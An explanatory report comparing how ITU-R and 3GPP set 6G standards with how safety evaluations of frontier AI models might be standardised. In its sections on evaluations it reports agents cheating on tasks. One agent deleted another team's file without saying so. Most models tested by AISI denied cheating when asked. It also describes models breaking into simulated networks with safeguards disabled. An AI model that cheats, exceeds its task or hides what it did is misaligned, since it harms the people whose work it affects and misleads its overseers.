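# The ITU-R process for 6G and whether AI safety evaluation standards could be set the same way

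## The 6G process, AI safety evaluations and the argument that links them

6G is the sixth generation of mobile networks, due to enter service around 2030. Its official name is IMT-2030 (IMT is short for International Mobile Telecommunications). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, decides which radio technologies may carry that name. Through the ITU, governments, equipment makers and network operators agree in advance on what a 6G technology must be able to do and how to test it. Safety testing of the most capable AI models has no procedure as settled as this. AI developers, government institutes and private firms largely design their own tests. The question is whether a similar process could produce standards for those tests, get developers to use them and keep them up to date.

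### ITU, its radio sector and 3GPP

ITU was founded in 1865. In 2020 it had 193 member states and more than 900 other members, including companies and universities. Its radiocommunication sector, ITU-R, works under a rulebook called Resolution ITU-R 1, which ITU has revised nine times since 1993 (ITU, 2023). Under these rules, ITU-R must ensure fair and efficient use of the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that phones, broadcasters, satellites and radars share. It must also study radio matters and adopt recommendations on them.

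Working Party 5D, an ITU-R group of experts, drafts the documents for each mobile generation. Study Group 5 sits above it and approves or adopts the drafts, depending on their type. The Radiocommunication Assembly, at the top, sets up the study groups and approves their programme of work. According to ITU's *IMT towards 2030 and beyond (IMT-2030)*, the 2023 Assembly confirmed the name IMT-2030 and approved its framework, which describes what the new generation is for. ITU-R had already taken 3G, 4G and 5G (officially IMT-2000, IMT-Advanced and IMT-2020) through the same process.

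ITU-R leaves the design of the technology to others, mainly the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), where company engineers write the specifications for mobile networks. ATIS, 3GPP's American partner, dates the founding agreement to December 1998 and lists seven partners today: two standards bodies from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States. 3GPP relies on these bodies' formal procedures for agreeing technical standards. According to 3GPP, its specifications have no legal standing until the partners publish them as their own standards.

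Hyunjoong Lee, an engineer at Samsung, compares ITU-R to an architect and 3GPP to a builder. Lee writes in *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization* that ITU-R sets the minimum requirements, timetable and evaluation methods, and 3GPP then develops a technology that meets them. The comparison is useful, but it makes the two sound more separate than they are. Lee, for example, works for a company that makes phones and network equipment, and also chairs the group that coordinates the 6G work inside ITU-R's Working Party 5D.

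A candidate technology is one that someone submits to ITU-R for recognition as 6G, and whoever submits it is the proponent. 3GPP will be the main proponent, but others may apply. The proponent evaluates its own candidate first, and then independent evaluation groups, which register with ITU-R for this purpose, check it. They check the design by simulation, calculation and inspection of the documents. In a conformance test, by contrast, a laboratory tests whether a finished product, such as a phone, follows the specification.

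### Reports, Recommendations and treaty text

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to make, do or measure something. It lets people who have never dealt with one another build equipment that works together, or produce results that others can compare with their own. ITU-R issues several kinds of document, and their names mislead outsiders, because "Recommendation" sounds weaker than it is and "Report" sounds like journalism.

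ITU defines an ITU-R Report as a technical, operational or procedural statement that a study group prepares on a given subject. The study group can approve it on its own, normally by consensus of the member states at the meeting. A Recommendation has more weight. It gives specifications, requirements, data or guidance that ITU considers a sufficient basis for international cooperation. The study group must adopt the draft, and the member states must then approve it.

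Governments approve ITU-R Recommendations, but ITU describes its Recommendations as international technical standards whose use is not mandatory. By contrast, the Radio Regulations, the treaty on the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, bind the governments that are party to them, and those governments revise the text at world conferences. ITU notes that compliance with a Recommendation becomes mandatory where the Radio Regulations incorporate it by reference. ITU-R handles those Recommendations more strictly. A study group cannot use the shortcut that combines adoption and approval in one exchange of letters, and it cannot revise their wording as an editorial change.

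6G uses both types of voluntary document, Recommendations and Reports. The framework is a Recommendation, and the final document specifying the recognised technologies will be one too if the process runs as it did for 5G. The performance requirements and the evaluation guidelines, which Working Party 5D finished drafting in 2026, are Reports. The values a candidate has to meet are therefore in the lower-ranking type of document, but ITU-R still uses them to decide which candidates to recognise. A Recommendation can also become legally binding when a national law, a spectrum licence or a contract requires a company to follow it.

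An AI safety evaluation standard set this way would therefore be a voluntary text agreed by governments and companies, not a treaty, though a legislature might later make it binding.

### What a safety evaluation is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations broadly, as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after its release. Safety evaluations are narrower. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes their aim as measuring one or more safety-relevant capabilities or behaviours. In other words, they test whether a model can or does behave in ways that could cause serious harm.

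A recent example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, whatever their official names. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. An earlier range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model first completed it in the spring of 2026. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models in its title broke into the network in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

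The test conditions limit what the result shows. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The test did not measure whether anyone with a subscription can now break into a well-guarded company, although a reader who knew only "12 out of 12" might think so.

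### Three kinds of test

Zero Energy is a capability test, which measures what a model can do under favourable conditions. Switching off the safeguards makes sense for this purpose because a refusal would hide the model's skill. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly ran a capability test on the Chinese model Kimi K3. One part, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measured whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack.

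A propensity test measures what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Both kinds of test are needed because, as Casper and Mindermann (2026) explain in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a dangerous capability shows that harm is possible, but the likelihood of harm depends partly on the system's propensity to use that capability. A model can have a capability and a propensity not to use it, as the essay *thinking about propensity evaluations* shows with GPT-3.5. This older OpenAI model usually declined requests for harmful content, but users could still extract that content by "jailbreaking" the model, which means wording a request to get round its safeguards.

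A common propensity test for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, measures how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra, the same model that broke into Zero Energy on every attempt, had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. A model can therefore have an alarming score on a capability test and a reassuring one on a propensity test, so neither score can replace the other.

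AISI also tests for cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five frontier models a set of cyber tasks in July 2026, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. This finding is not comparable with Gray Swan's percentages because the tasks were different. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in the training data for new models. A shared standard would have to settle which tasks count and how testers can compare results on unpublished tasks.

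Checks on how a company manages risk assess the organisation rather than the model. Casper and Mindermann point out that when a developer's own tests turn up something worrying, the resulting risk depends largely on what the company does next. It might escalate the finding and fix the problem, or play it down in favour of other priorities. Testing the model would not reveal which, so an auditor would have to look at who receives the results, who can stop a release, and whether anyone has ever done so.

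Such a check is often made against the company's own safety framework, a document in which a developer commits to specified safeguards once its models reach specified thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer first names capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. It then tests each model for those capabilities and uses the results to decide what to do. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most such initiatives remain voluntary. Casper and Mindermann report that outside audits of whether companies keep to good practice are uncommon, and that some companies have revised their frameworks after a model crossed an earlier threshold.

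### The argument

The argument for setting AI safety evaluation standards the way 6G standards are set is an analogy. Companies that compete for the same customers, and governments that compete for industrial advantage, have agreed for several generations of mobile technology on what to aim for, how to test it and when to revise it. The inference is that a similar process could bring AI developers and governments to do the same for safety evaluations. This inference is only as strong as the similarity between the two cases in the features that made the mobile process work.

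A later section covers a published proposal to copy 3GPP for AI. The five premises below are this report's own reconstruction of the argument. If all five hold, the 6G process is a reasonable model for AI safety evaluations.

1. The parties that matter would take part and could agree. For AI these include at least the developers of the most capable models and the governments of the countries where they work, the United States and China above all. The 6G counterparts already meet in Working Party 5D.

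2. Safety can be written as measurable requirements. A 6G performance requirement is a minimum value or function that a candidate must show under stated test conditions. An AI requirement of the same form would need something to measure, conditions to measure it under, and a line between a pass and a fail.

3. Parties other than the developer can check those requirements. This takes access to the model and the skill to test it, as well as results that the developer's rivals would accept. In the 6G process the independent evaluation groups have this job.

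4. Developers would have reason to follow a voluntary text. Following it means more than running the tests. A developer would also have to act on a bad result, perhaps by delaying a product while a competitor releases one.

5. The text could be revised as fast as the technology changes. Mobile generations arrive roughly ten years apart, and ITU-R has fitted its work to that rhythm. For AI, the revisions would have to keep pace with the models under test.

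A usable standard requires participation, measurable requirements and outside checking. The requirements have to be written down before anyone can check them. The premise about voluntary adoption concerns how the standard spreads, and it is the one premise that a government could make unnecessary, by putting the tests into law. Revision determines how long the standard stays useful.

A premise may also hold for one part of AI safety and fail for another. A break-in on a cyber range, a rate of cheating and a company's procedure for stopping a release differ greatly in how they can be measured, opened to outsiders and agreed on with a competitor.

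## How a radio technology becomes a 6G Recommendation

ITU-R's timetable for 6G, *WP 5D timeline for IMT-2030*, covers nine years, from 2021 to the 63rd meeting of Working Party 5D in June 2030. Nobody can submit a technology until February 2027. Before then, the working party decides what a 6G technology must do, how evaluators should test it and what counts as a pass.

ITU's *Principles for the process of future development of IMT-2020 and IMT-2030* (2023), known as Resolution ITU-R 65-1, sets the rules for the process. The Radiocommunication Assembly adopted the resolution in 2015, in time for 5G, and revised it in 2023. It requires ITU-R to define minimum requirements and evaluation criteria, invite proposals from its members and outside organisations, evaluate those proposals and build consensus before writing the detailed specifications. Every proposal must have an equal opportunity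 to be evaluated against the requirements, which should include nothing unnecessary carried over from older technology.

ITU's *Submission, evaluation process and consensus building for IMT-2030*, known as IMT-2030/2, lists the numbered steps and their dates. Working Party 5D issued it in October 2024 and finished a revision two years later.

### The texts that come before any proposal

ITU (2023) published the framework as Recommendation M.2160, which sets out six usage scenarios. Three extend what 5G already does: immersive communication, such as interactive video; very reliable communication with little delay; and connections for huge numbers of sensors and other devices. The other three are coverage for people and places that lack it, support for AI and distributed computing, and sensing, in which the network detects objects much as a radar does. According to Lee, Working Party 5D finished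 the text in June 2023. The following month, the group described it to more than 35 outside bodies, including 3GPP, in ITU's *LIAISON STATEMENT TO EXTERNAL ORGANIZATIONS* (2023). Future proponents therefore had over three years' notice before submissions opened.

These aims are too broad to serve as a pass-or-fail test for a candidate technology. In February 2026, Working Party 5D agreed by consensus on 20 performance requirements that can serve as one, according to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026). ITU cautions that these are minimum levels and that a technology that meets them may perform differently in a real network. Until Study Group 5 approves the draft requirements, only the ITU-R members working on them have access to them.

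The evaluation guidelines followed in June 2026. They define seven test environments, each combining a usage scenario with a type of place, such as immersive communication in the countryside or sensing inside a factory. Evaluators who use the same environments should get results that others can compare.

Working Party 5D decided last how many of these tests a candidate has to pass. The number was missing from the 2024 version of IMT-2030/2 and was due in a later revision. In May 2026 China, Japan and South Korea jointly submitted *Proposals on IMT-2030 process including evaluation and submission relative aspects* (2026), which only ITU members can read. In October the working party completed a third Report, which contains the application forms and the pass rule. *Oct 2026* (2026), a post on the IEEE Communications Society's Techblog, reproduces the rule from the draft.

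A single radio interface, meaning one complete design for the link between phones and base stations, must meet the minimum requirements in at least six of the seven test environments. The rule also fixes how many must come from each scenario, so the only environment a candidate can skip is one of the two for sensing. The candidate must also meet the requirements for either wide coverage or AI, so a technology could be called 6G without meeting the AI requirements. Proponents may also submit a set of complementary interfaces. Each member of the set needs to pass in only four environments, but the set must cover all seven.

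An AI safety standard would also need a rule for combining test results. If a model passed the tests for cyber attacks but failed those for cheating, a list of thresholds would not determine whether it met the standard. Judging by the 6G process, agreeing on this rule can take longer than agreeing on the tests, although the public record does not show whether Working Party 5D found the rule difficult or simply dealt with it last.

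Study Group 5 met in Geneva on 30 November and 1 December 2026 and was due to approve both the requirements and the guidelines. The outcome is not yet public, and ITU's list of meeting documents, last updated on 30 November, does not show it. Approval is likely because the experts had already reached consensus and there is a precedent in the three matching 5G Reports, which ITU lists as all approved on 20 November 2017. A refusal would leave Working Party 5D about ten weeks to fix the texts before submissions open.

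### The eight steps

Step 1 is the invitation. The Radiocommunication Bureau, ITU-R's permanent office, sent it on 23 October 2024 as a circular letter, ITU's *Invitation for submission of proposals for candidate radio interface technologies* (2024). It went to governments and to the companies, universities and other members that take part in Study Group 5, 16 months before the requirements were finished. The Bureau has since added to the letter twice, in February 2026, the month Working Party 5D finished the requirements, and in June 2026, the month it finished the guidelines. Resolution 65-1 instructs the Bureau's director to send such a letter, so calling off the invitation would presumably have taken a new decision by the Radiocommunication Assembly.

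In Step 2, proponents design their candidates outside ITU-R. This step takes up most of the schedule, lasting 52 months from October 2024 to February 2029. It produces a technology and a description of it. ITU-R cannot stop or change a design at this stage, and only the developers can abandon it.

Proponents submit their candidates in Step 3, between February 2027 and February 2029. A proponent can be a government, a company or other member, or an outside organisation that ITU-R has invited. The proponent fills in the templates and must attach an evaluation, either its own or another party's that it endorses. It should also state that it complies with ITU's patent policy. The Bureau confirms receipt in writing and passes the submission to Working Party 5D. The Bureau can treat a submission without an evaluation as incomplete, but it does not judge the technology. Working Party 5D will open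 the submission period with a workshop on 10 February 2027. ITU (2026) estimates that each proponent will have 20 to 30 minutes to present its plans, and each independent evaluation group about ten minutes.

In Step 4, the independent evaluation groups write reports on the candidates. IMT-2030/2 encourages the groups to register during 2027 and sets October 2029 as the cut-off for their reports. The groups may add their own methods if they share them with the other groups. They cannot reject a candidate, but Working Party 5D takes their conclusions into account.

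During Step 5, which runs alongside this work, Working Party 5D follows the evaluations, answers requests for guidance and tries to keep the groups' results comparable. The output is correspondence with the evaluators, and no candidate can fail at this step.

Step 6 is the first point at which a candidate can fail. Working Party 5D assesses whether it meets the minimum requirements, including the pass rule, and records the assessment in a document. A candidate that falls short does not go forward, but its proponent may return to an earlier step, revise the design or combine it with someone else's. This gives a weak candidate several chances to pass, which suits an organisation that wants as few incompatible technologies as possible. For a dangerous AI model, a second attempt would be acceptable only if the developer fixed the danger rather than just training the model to do better on the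 test.

Step 7 is the decision, due in February 2030. Working Party 5D considers the candidates that passed Step 6 and seeks a result with wide industry support, merging proposals if necessary. Before ITU-R standardises the chosen specifications, Resolution 65-1 requires it to publish a Report documenting that they meet the requirements. Working Party 5D can withhold its agreement at this step. Study Group 5 can also refuse to approve the Report, and because it normally approves Reports by consensus, an objection from a member state could delay approval.

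In Step 8, Working Party 5D writes the Recommendation in enough detail for equipment from anywhere in the world to work together. The group starts drafting in June 2029, eight months before the formal decision in Step 7 on what the text should contain, so ITU-R evidently expects that decision to be predictable. Study Group 5 can decline to adopt the finished draft, and the member states can decline to approve it. IMT-2030/2 also lists a ninth step, implementation, which takes place outside ITU-R and includes field trials, manufacture and roaming agreements.

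Working Party 5D, which wrote the requirements, therefore also coordinates the checks and decides who has passed. Independent evaluators supply evidence, but their influence depends on how seriously the working party takes it. Publication limits the working party's freedom somewhat, because outsiders will be able to compare the evidence with the decision. ITU's public web page *IMT-2030 submission and evaluation process for first release of IMT-2030* has places for the proponents' documents and the evaluation reports. Most were still empty in 2026 because submissions had not yet opened.

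ITU-R's Reports on requirements, evaluation and submission are a better model for an AI safety evaluation standard than the Recommendation that comes out of Step 8, which specifies the technology that passed. ITU-R completes these Reports before the first candidate arrives, so the relevant part of the process is shorter than the full nine years. For 6G, the time from the approved framework to the Study Group 5 meeting was just over three years, compared with just over two for 5G.

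### Whether 6G is due in mid or late 2030

Published dates for the final Recommendation differ by about half a year because they refer to different events. Lee expects official approval by June 2030. The IEEE ComSoc Techblog post gives November or December 2030 for the final Recommendation.

Working Party 5D is due to complete the specifications in June 2030, according to IMT-2030/2. Study Group 5 then adopts them and the member states approve them, but ITU's schedule gives no date for either step. An estimate on IEEE ComSoc Techblog, which its author labels as conjecture, allows for another Working Party 5D meeting in October 2030 to review final changes. An earlier post on the blog left open Study Group 5 approval as late as early 2031. Late 2030 is therefore a better estimate than June for an approved Recommendation.

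### How 3GPP designs the candidate

According to *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), companies take part in 3GPP on equal terms, and a decision stands when there is "no sustained objection". 3GPP has three large groups, one for the radio network, one for services and the overall system, and one for the core network and terminals. Sixteen working groups beneath them do the detailed work.

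3GPP uses a study item to find out whether an idea is feasible and a work item to specify it. A study item ends in a Technical Report, while a work item produces a Technical Specification, which manufacturers build from. 3GPP develops specifications in three overlapping stages. In Stage 1, engineers set out what the service must do. One requirement in a 6G study, for example, is that the network deliver a 400-kilobyte burst of data for AI image generation within 50 milliseconds. In Stage 2, engineers design the architecture, which is the parts of the system and how they relate. In Stage 3, they define the protocols, which are the exact messages those parts exchange. They cannot finish the protocols until their colleagues have agreed on the architecture and the security design.

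3GPP publishes its work in numbered releases. Release 20 contains the 6G studies, though roughly half of its capacity still goes to improving 5G. Release 21 will contain the first 6G specifications and form the basis of the submission to ITU-R. Each stage of a release ends with a freeze, after which engineers correct errors but no longer add functions. The last freeze, called the interface freeze, fixes the message definitions in a form precise enough for software to read.

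Delegates make many decisions piecemeal at quarterly meetings. In June 2026 the radio group agreed on an additional error-correcting code, postponed a decision on another way of shaping the signal, and left open how 6G would run alongside 5G. By September, according to the Techblog, delegates had narrowed the question of running 6G alongside 5G to two options. A phone could use both networks at once, with 6G as the main connection, or the two networks could run separately. A company that loses one of these arguments can still win the next, which gives it some reason to keep taking part.

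Some ideas go through joint research before 3GPP takes them up. Kumar, Ozates and colleagues (2026), in *ETSI ISG MAT*, describe a group that ETSI, 3GPP's European partner, set up at the end of 2024 to compare ways for several users to share a radio channel. The group is open to companies and universities that do not belong to ETSI. In its first report, it compared new techniques with those 3GPP already specifies. Several independent implementations confirmed the results, but 3GPP is free to ignore them. Kumar and colleagues stress that related proposals from operators and manufacturers show interest but have not been agreed.

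### How the two calendars fit together

3GPP planned its two 6G releases around ITU-R's deadlines. The table combines dates from IMT-2030/2, the Techblog, and Ngo and colleagues.

| Date | ITU-R | 3GPP |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Requirements still in preparation | Study of the 6G radio interface begins |
| February 2026 | Working Party 5D agrees the requirements | |
| June 2026 | Working Party 5D agrees the evaluation guidelines | First 6G radio study approved; Release 21 timetable agreed |
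| October 2026 | Working Party 5D completes the submission templates | |
| February 2027 | Submissions open | |
| March 2027 | | Stage 1 freeze; work on the radio specifications begins |
| June 2027 | | Study of the 6G radio interface due to end |
| June 2028 | | Stage 2 freeze |
| December 2028 | | Stage 3 freeze |
| February 2029 | Submissions close | |
| March 2029 | | Interface freeze |
| October 2029 | Evaluation reports due | |
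| February 2030 | Working Party 5D decides | |
| June 2030 | Working Party 5D completes the specifications | |

The schedule is tightest in the winter of 2028–29. ITU-R stops taking submissions 12 days before its February meeting, so 3GPP has only weeks after the Stage 3 freeze to assemble its candidate and the accompanying evaluation. The interface freeze comes a month too late for the submission, but this should matter little because evaluators assess radio performance from a description of the design and do not need the final message formats. The Techblog's author expects 3GPP to make an early, informal contribution in mid-2027 and to send the formal one through its American partner, ATIS, in late 2028 or early 2029. A proponent that misses the deadline can still submit a proposal later, because the dates in IMT-2030/2 apply to the first invitation and Resolution 65-1 provides for later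 proposals.

ITU-R and 3GPP influence each other. 3GPP began studying the radio interface eight months before ITU-R had agreed on its requirements, and it wrote requirements of its own. Its first 6G radio study covers deployment scenarios and required capabilities, and according to Microwave Journal's *First 6G RAN Study Approved*, 3GPP can now contribute it to ITU-R's process. Engineers who know what they can build thus help inform the body that will judge the result, so ITU-R is unlikely to set impossible requirements and the main candidate is unlikely to fail.

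Mobile companies settle most of their differences in 3GPP, so ITU-R can expect one main candidate that nearly the whole industry has helped to write. Its Working Party 5D therefore largely avoids having to judge between rival companies. AI developers have no equivalent of 3GPP. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each design their own models, so a body that evaluated those models would have to judge rival products one by one, and each verdict would help one company against another.

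### What ITU-R leaves to others

ITU-R's Recommendation will cover only the radio link. 3GPP alone sets the standards for the core network, which identifies subscribers, routes their traffic and connects them to the internet. According to the earlier Techblog post, ITU's telecommunication sector, ITU-T, was supposed to issue the core network standards for 5G and 6G, but 3GPP decided years ago not to send it the specifications. No ITU body will therefore test whether a 6G core network is secure or works well. The ITU has kept its role in the radio link, which its member governments can also influence through their control of the radio spectrum.

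Governments choose the frequencies in a separate procedure. According to the Techblog, they are expected to do so for 6G at a world radio conference in Shanghai in October and November 2027, well after the companies have begun to design the equipment. ITU-R then describes how to use the frequencies in a separate Recommendation. For 5G, that Recommendation was approved only after the one with the radio specifications.

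3GPP in turn leaves a good deal to the manufacturers. Much of the 6G network will use AI, for instance to direct radio beams or to compress the reports that phones send about signal quality. Ngo and colleagues find that 3GPP is standardising how companies collect data, transfer a model, monitor its performance and let the operator keep control, but not the AI models themselves. This lets manufacturers keep their algorithms private, but makes it harder to check that one company's model works with another's equipment. Competitors have so far agreed to standardise only the handling of AI models, despite the industry's decades of practice at writing common specifications.

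## Who takes part and what counts as consensus

The comparison with 6G works only if AI developers and governments would take part in writing safety evaluation standards and could agree on the text. Standards bodies use "agreement" in a particular sense that requires less than most outsiders expect.

### What consensus means

Consensus falls between unanimity, which requires every member to support a text, and majority voting, in which the larger side wins. Under consensus, a member may dislike a text and still let it pass, but the group has to work through serious objections before it moves on. ISO, which publishes international standards for most industries, and IEC, which publishes them for electrical technology, define consensus as general agreement in which no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. They add that it need not be unanimous.

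Standards bodies differ in whose opposition counts. In ITU-R, one member state's delegation can stop a study group from adopting a draft Recommendation at a meeting, and the chair must then try to resolve the objection. Once the group has adopted the draft, member states can approve it by letter if at least 70% of the replies are in favour. Resolution 14, as summarised in ITU (2026), invites companies and other non-state members to join the search for consensus in study groups. These members can argue against a draft but cannot block it.

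Under 3GPP's rule of no sustained objection, a delegate who wants to stop a proposal has to explain why and keep objecting after the chair has looked for a compromise. If the deadlock lasts, 3GPP's working procedures allow a vote, and the proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast. Formal votes are rare, but delegates know the rule, so a company without allies gains little by holding out. Large companies often hold several memberships through subsidiaries in different regions, which gives them more votes than a small firm.

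ISO and IEC rely more on counting votes. Experts on a committee first look for consensus, and then each country casts one vote through its national standards body, such as ANSI for the United States. A draft standard passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical reasons do not count.

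The United States or China could hold up an AI evaluation standard alone under ITU-R's rule, but not under the ISO and IEC rule. A standard adopted despite American objections would still probably change little at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because companies can choose whether to follow a voluntary standard, whatever the voting rule.

### States and companies

Global Partners Digital, which tracks international forums on digital policy, distinguishes multilateral forums, where governments decide and others have a limited part, from multi-stakeholder forums, where people from outside government have a formal role. ICANN is a well-known multi-stakeholder forum. It coordinates key parts of the system of website addresses, as CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* explains.

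ITU-R is multilateral. Company employees write much of Working Party 5D's text, and some, including Samsung's Lee, chair its groups. But governments decide whether to adopt the result.

3GPP fits neither description well. Most of its members are companies, which make decisions among themselves, and government agencies that join have no special rights. Any organisation can become a member by joining one of the seven regional partners, but few do unless they make, sell, run or study mobile networks.

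### Why rivals agree on 6G

Manufacturers, operators and governments want different things from 6G. Equipment and chip makers want to sell a new generation of products. Those that hold patents also want their inventions in the specification, because every phone maker will then need a licence. Operators have to buy the equipment, and many are still trying to earn back what they spent on 5G. Their alliance, NGMN, has asked since 2023 that 6G not force them to replace 5G radio hardware. Governments want secure networks and a strong domestic industry. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), for example, supports a global 6G framework, developed with 3GPP, that reflects "sustainability, security and resilience".

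They all fear incompatible networks. In the 2000s the industry had two rival families of 3G, and many American phones did not work in Europe. A single standard lets manufacturers sell one design almost everywhere, operators choose between suppliers, and patent owners collect royalties worldwide. A company may fight hard over which error-correcting code goes into the specification, but it would rather lose that fight than have no common specification.

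Nokia, Apple, Huawei, InterDigital, Qualcomm, Samsung, Ericsson and ZTE sent Working Party 5D a joint proposal on the 6G requirements the month before it agreed them. The proposal, *Technical performance requirements for IMT-2030* (2026), is dated 21 January, and Huawei signed it through its Swedish subsidiary. These companies have many reasons to disagree. Phone makers such as Apple pay to use Qualcomm's and InterDigital's patents, and Apple and Qualcomm fought each other in court until 2019. The United States restricts the sale of Huawei and ZTE equipment on security grounds.

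Only ITU-R users can read the document, so outsiders cannot tell how far each company compromised. All eight companies are suppliers or patent owners. No operator or government signed, so the agreement is weak evidence that buyers were content. It does show that American and Chinese competitors can sign the same technical text during a trade conflict.

AI developers lack the main reason phone makers have to agree on a shared standard. A phone that cannot connect to the network cannot be sold, whereas an AI model works just as well if its developer tests it differently from everyone else. Developers would need some other reason to agree, such as lower testing costs, customers who ask for comparable results, or a shared fear of accidents that would discredit them all.

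### Who writes AI evaluation standards now

The formal international committee for AI is JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and IEC set up together in 2017. About forty countries vote in it, including the United States and China, and ANSI runs its secretariat. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify a company against it. The committee is also developing a series on testing, numbered 42119, which covers AI testing in general, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and the quality of systems that answer text prompts with text. These documents describe how to test a system but do not set a limit on how skilled it may be at breaking into networks.

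Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, under the regional standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Its members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, and foreign companies can take part through European subsidiaries that join a national committee. JTC 21 writes standards to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The standards cover matters such as risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring or medical devices. Complying with such a standard can bring a legal advantage, so companies follow the committee's work. That work mostly doesn't cover the most capable general-purpose models.

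NIST, the US national standards institute, is a government agency with no members. It publishes guidance and contributes drafts to outside committees. In January 2026 it issued draft advice on running automated benchmarks of language models, which are standard sets of tasks that software scores. Its AI centre, CAISI, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has also examined Chinese models, including Kimi K3 in the joint test with the UK. The Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025 and told it to help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

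AI safety institutes compare their methods, and sometimes test models jointly, through an international network. Its ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

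The developers have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded it in 2023, and two more, Amazon and Meta, joined the next year. The Forum publishes technical reports on evaluations, such as a taxonomy of the tests developers run before release, and helps members share information about threats.

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities, has the most mixed industry membership of these groups. Its founding members in 2020 included Alibaba and Google. It is known for measuring how fast computers run AI, and it also publishes AILuminate, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime and child sexual exploitation. MLCommons grades each model from poor to excellent and keeps some prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. A good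 grade means that a chatbot usually handles harmful requests well, but the model may still have dangerous capabilities that appear once a tester removes the safeguards.

In AI, different organizations have the formal procedures and the knowledge of frontier models. SC 42 has national votes and Chinese members, but it writes general methods. The safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum know how to test for dangerous capabilities, but they have no procedure for turning a test into an international standard and little or no Chinese participation. The 6G process combines formal procedure with technical knowledge because the engineers who write 3GPP's specifications often work for companies that also send delegates to ITU-R.

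### ITU's claim to a role in AI

ITU would like to do some of this work. Its mandate comes from Resolution 214, on AI in relation to telecommunications and information technology, which its member states adopted in Bucharest in 2022. In its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), ITU counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in preparation, and describes joint work with ISO and IEC. ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE contribute to a shared database of over 800 AI standards and technical publications.

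The number 470 is weaker evidence of expertise in frontier AI, because much of the work that ITU lists concerns networks and media, such as adding machine learning to 5G, predicting call quality and compressing images. The closest items to safety evaluation are a framework for benchmarking generative AI in telecoms and new work on the security of AI agents, including threats and identity management. Most of this takes place in ITU-T, the union's telecommunication standards sector, not in ITU-R. 3GPP does not send ITU-T its core network specifications, so ITU's success with 6G is little evidence that ITU-T can bring AI developers together.

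ITU-T has one standard that deals directly with evaluating large AI models, Recommendation F.748.44. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that ITU adopted it in March 2025 and that its promoters call it the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products are built. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is leading an effort to turn it into a testing system that backers hope will serve the whole world. The effort launched internationally in Geneva in July 2026. The standard gives China an ITU text to build on, though a benchmarking standard is not necessarily a safety standard, because a benchmark can measure any skill.

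At the same summit, on 9 July, ITU announced a focus group on AI agents. Focus groups gather experts before formal work on a standard begins. This one is to develop ways to identify agents, keep them within limits and make them accountable to the people they act for. According to The Next Web's *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026), ITU planned a first meeting in Paris in November and a second in Geneva in January 2027. The group will probably produce technical recommendations. No company had made a commitment at the launch. Stokel-Walker names among the backers Huawei, China Mobile, the French defence and technology company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments, none of which is a leading American AI developer.

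### The dispute over that role

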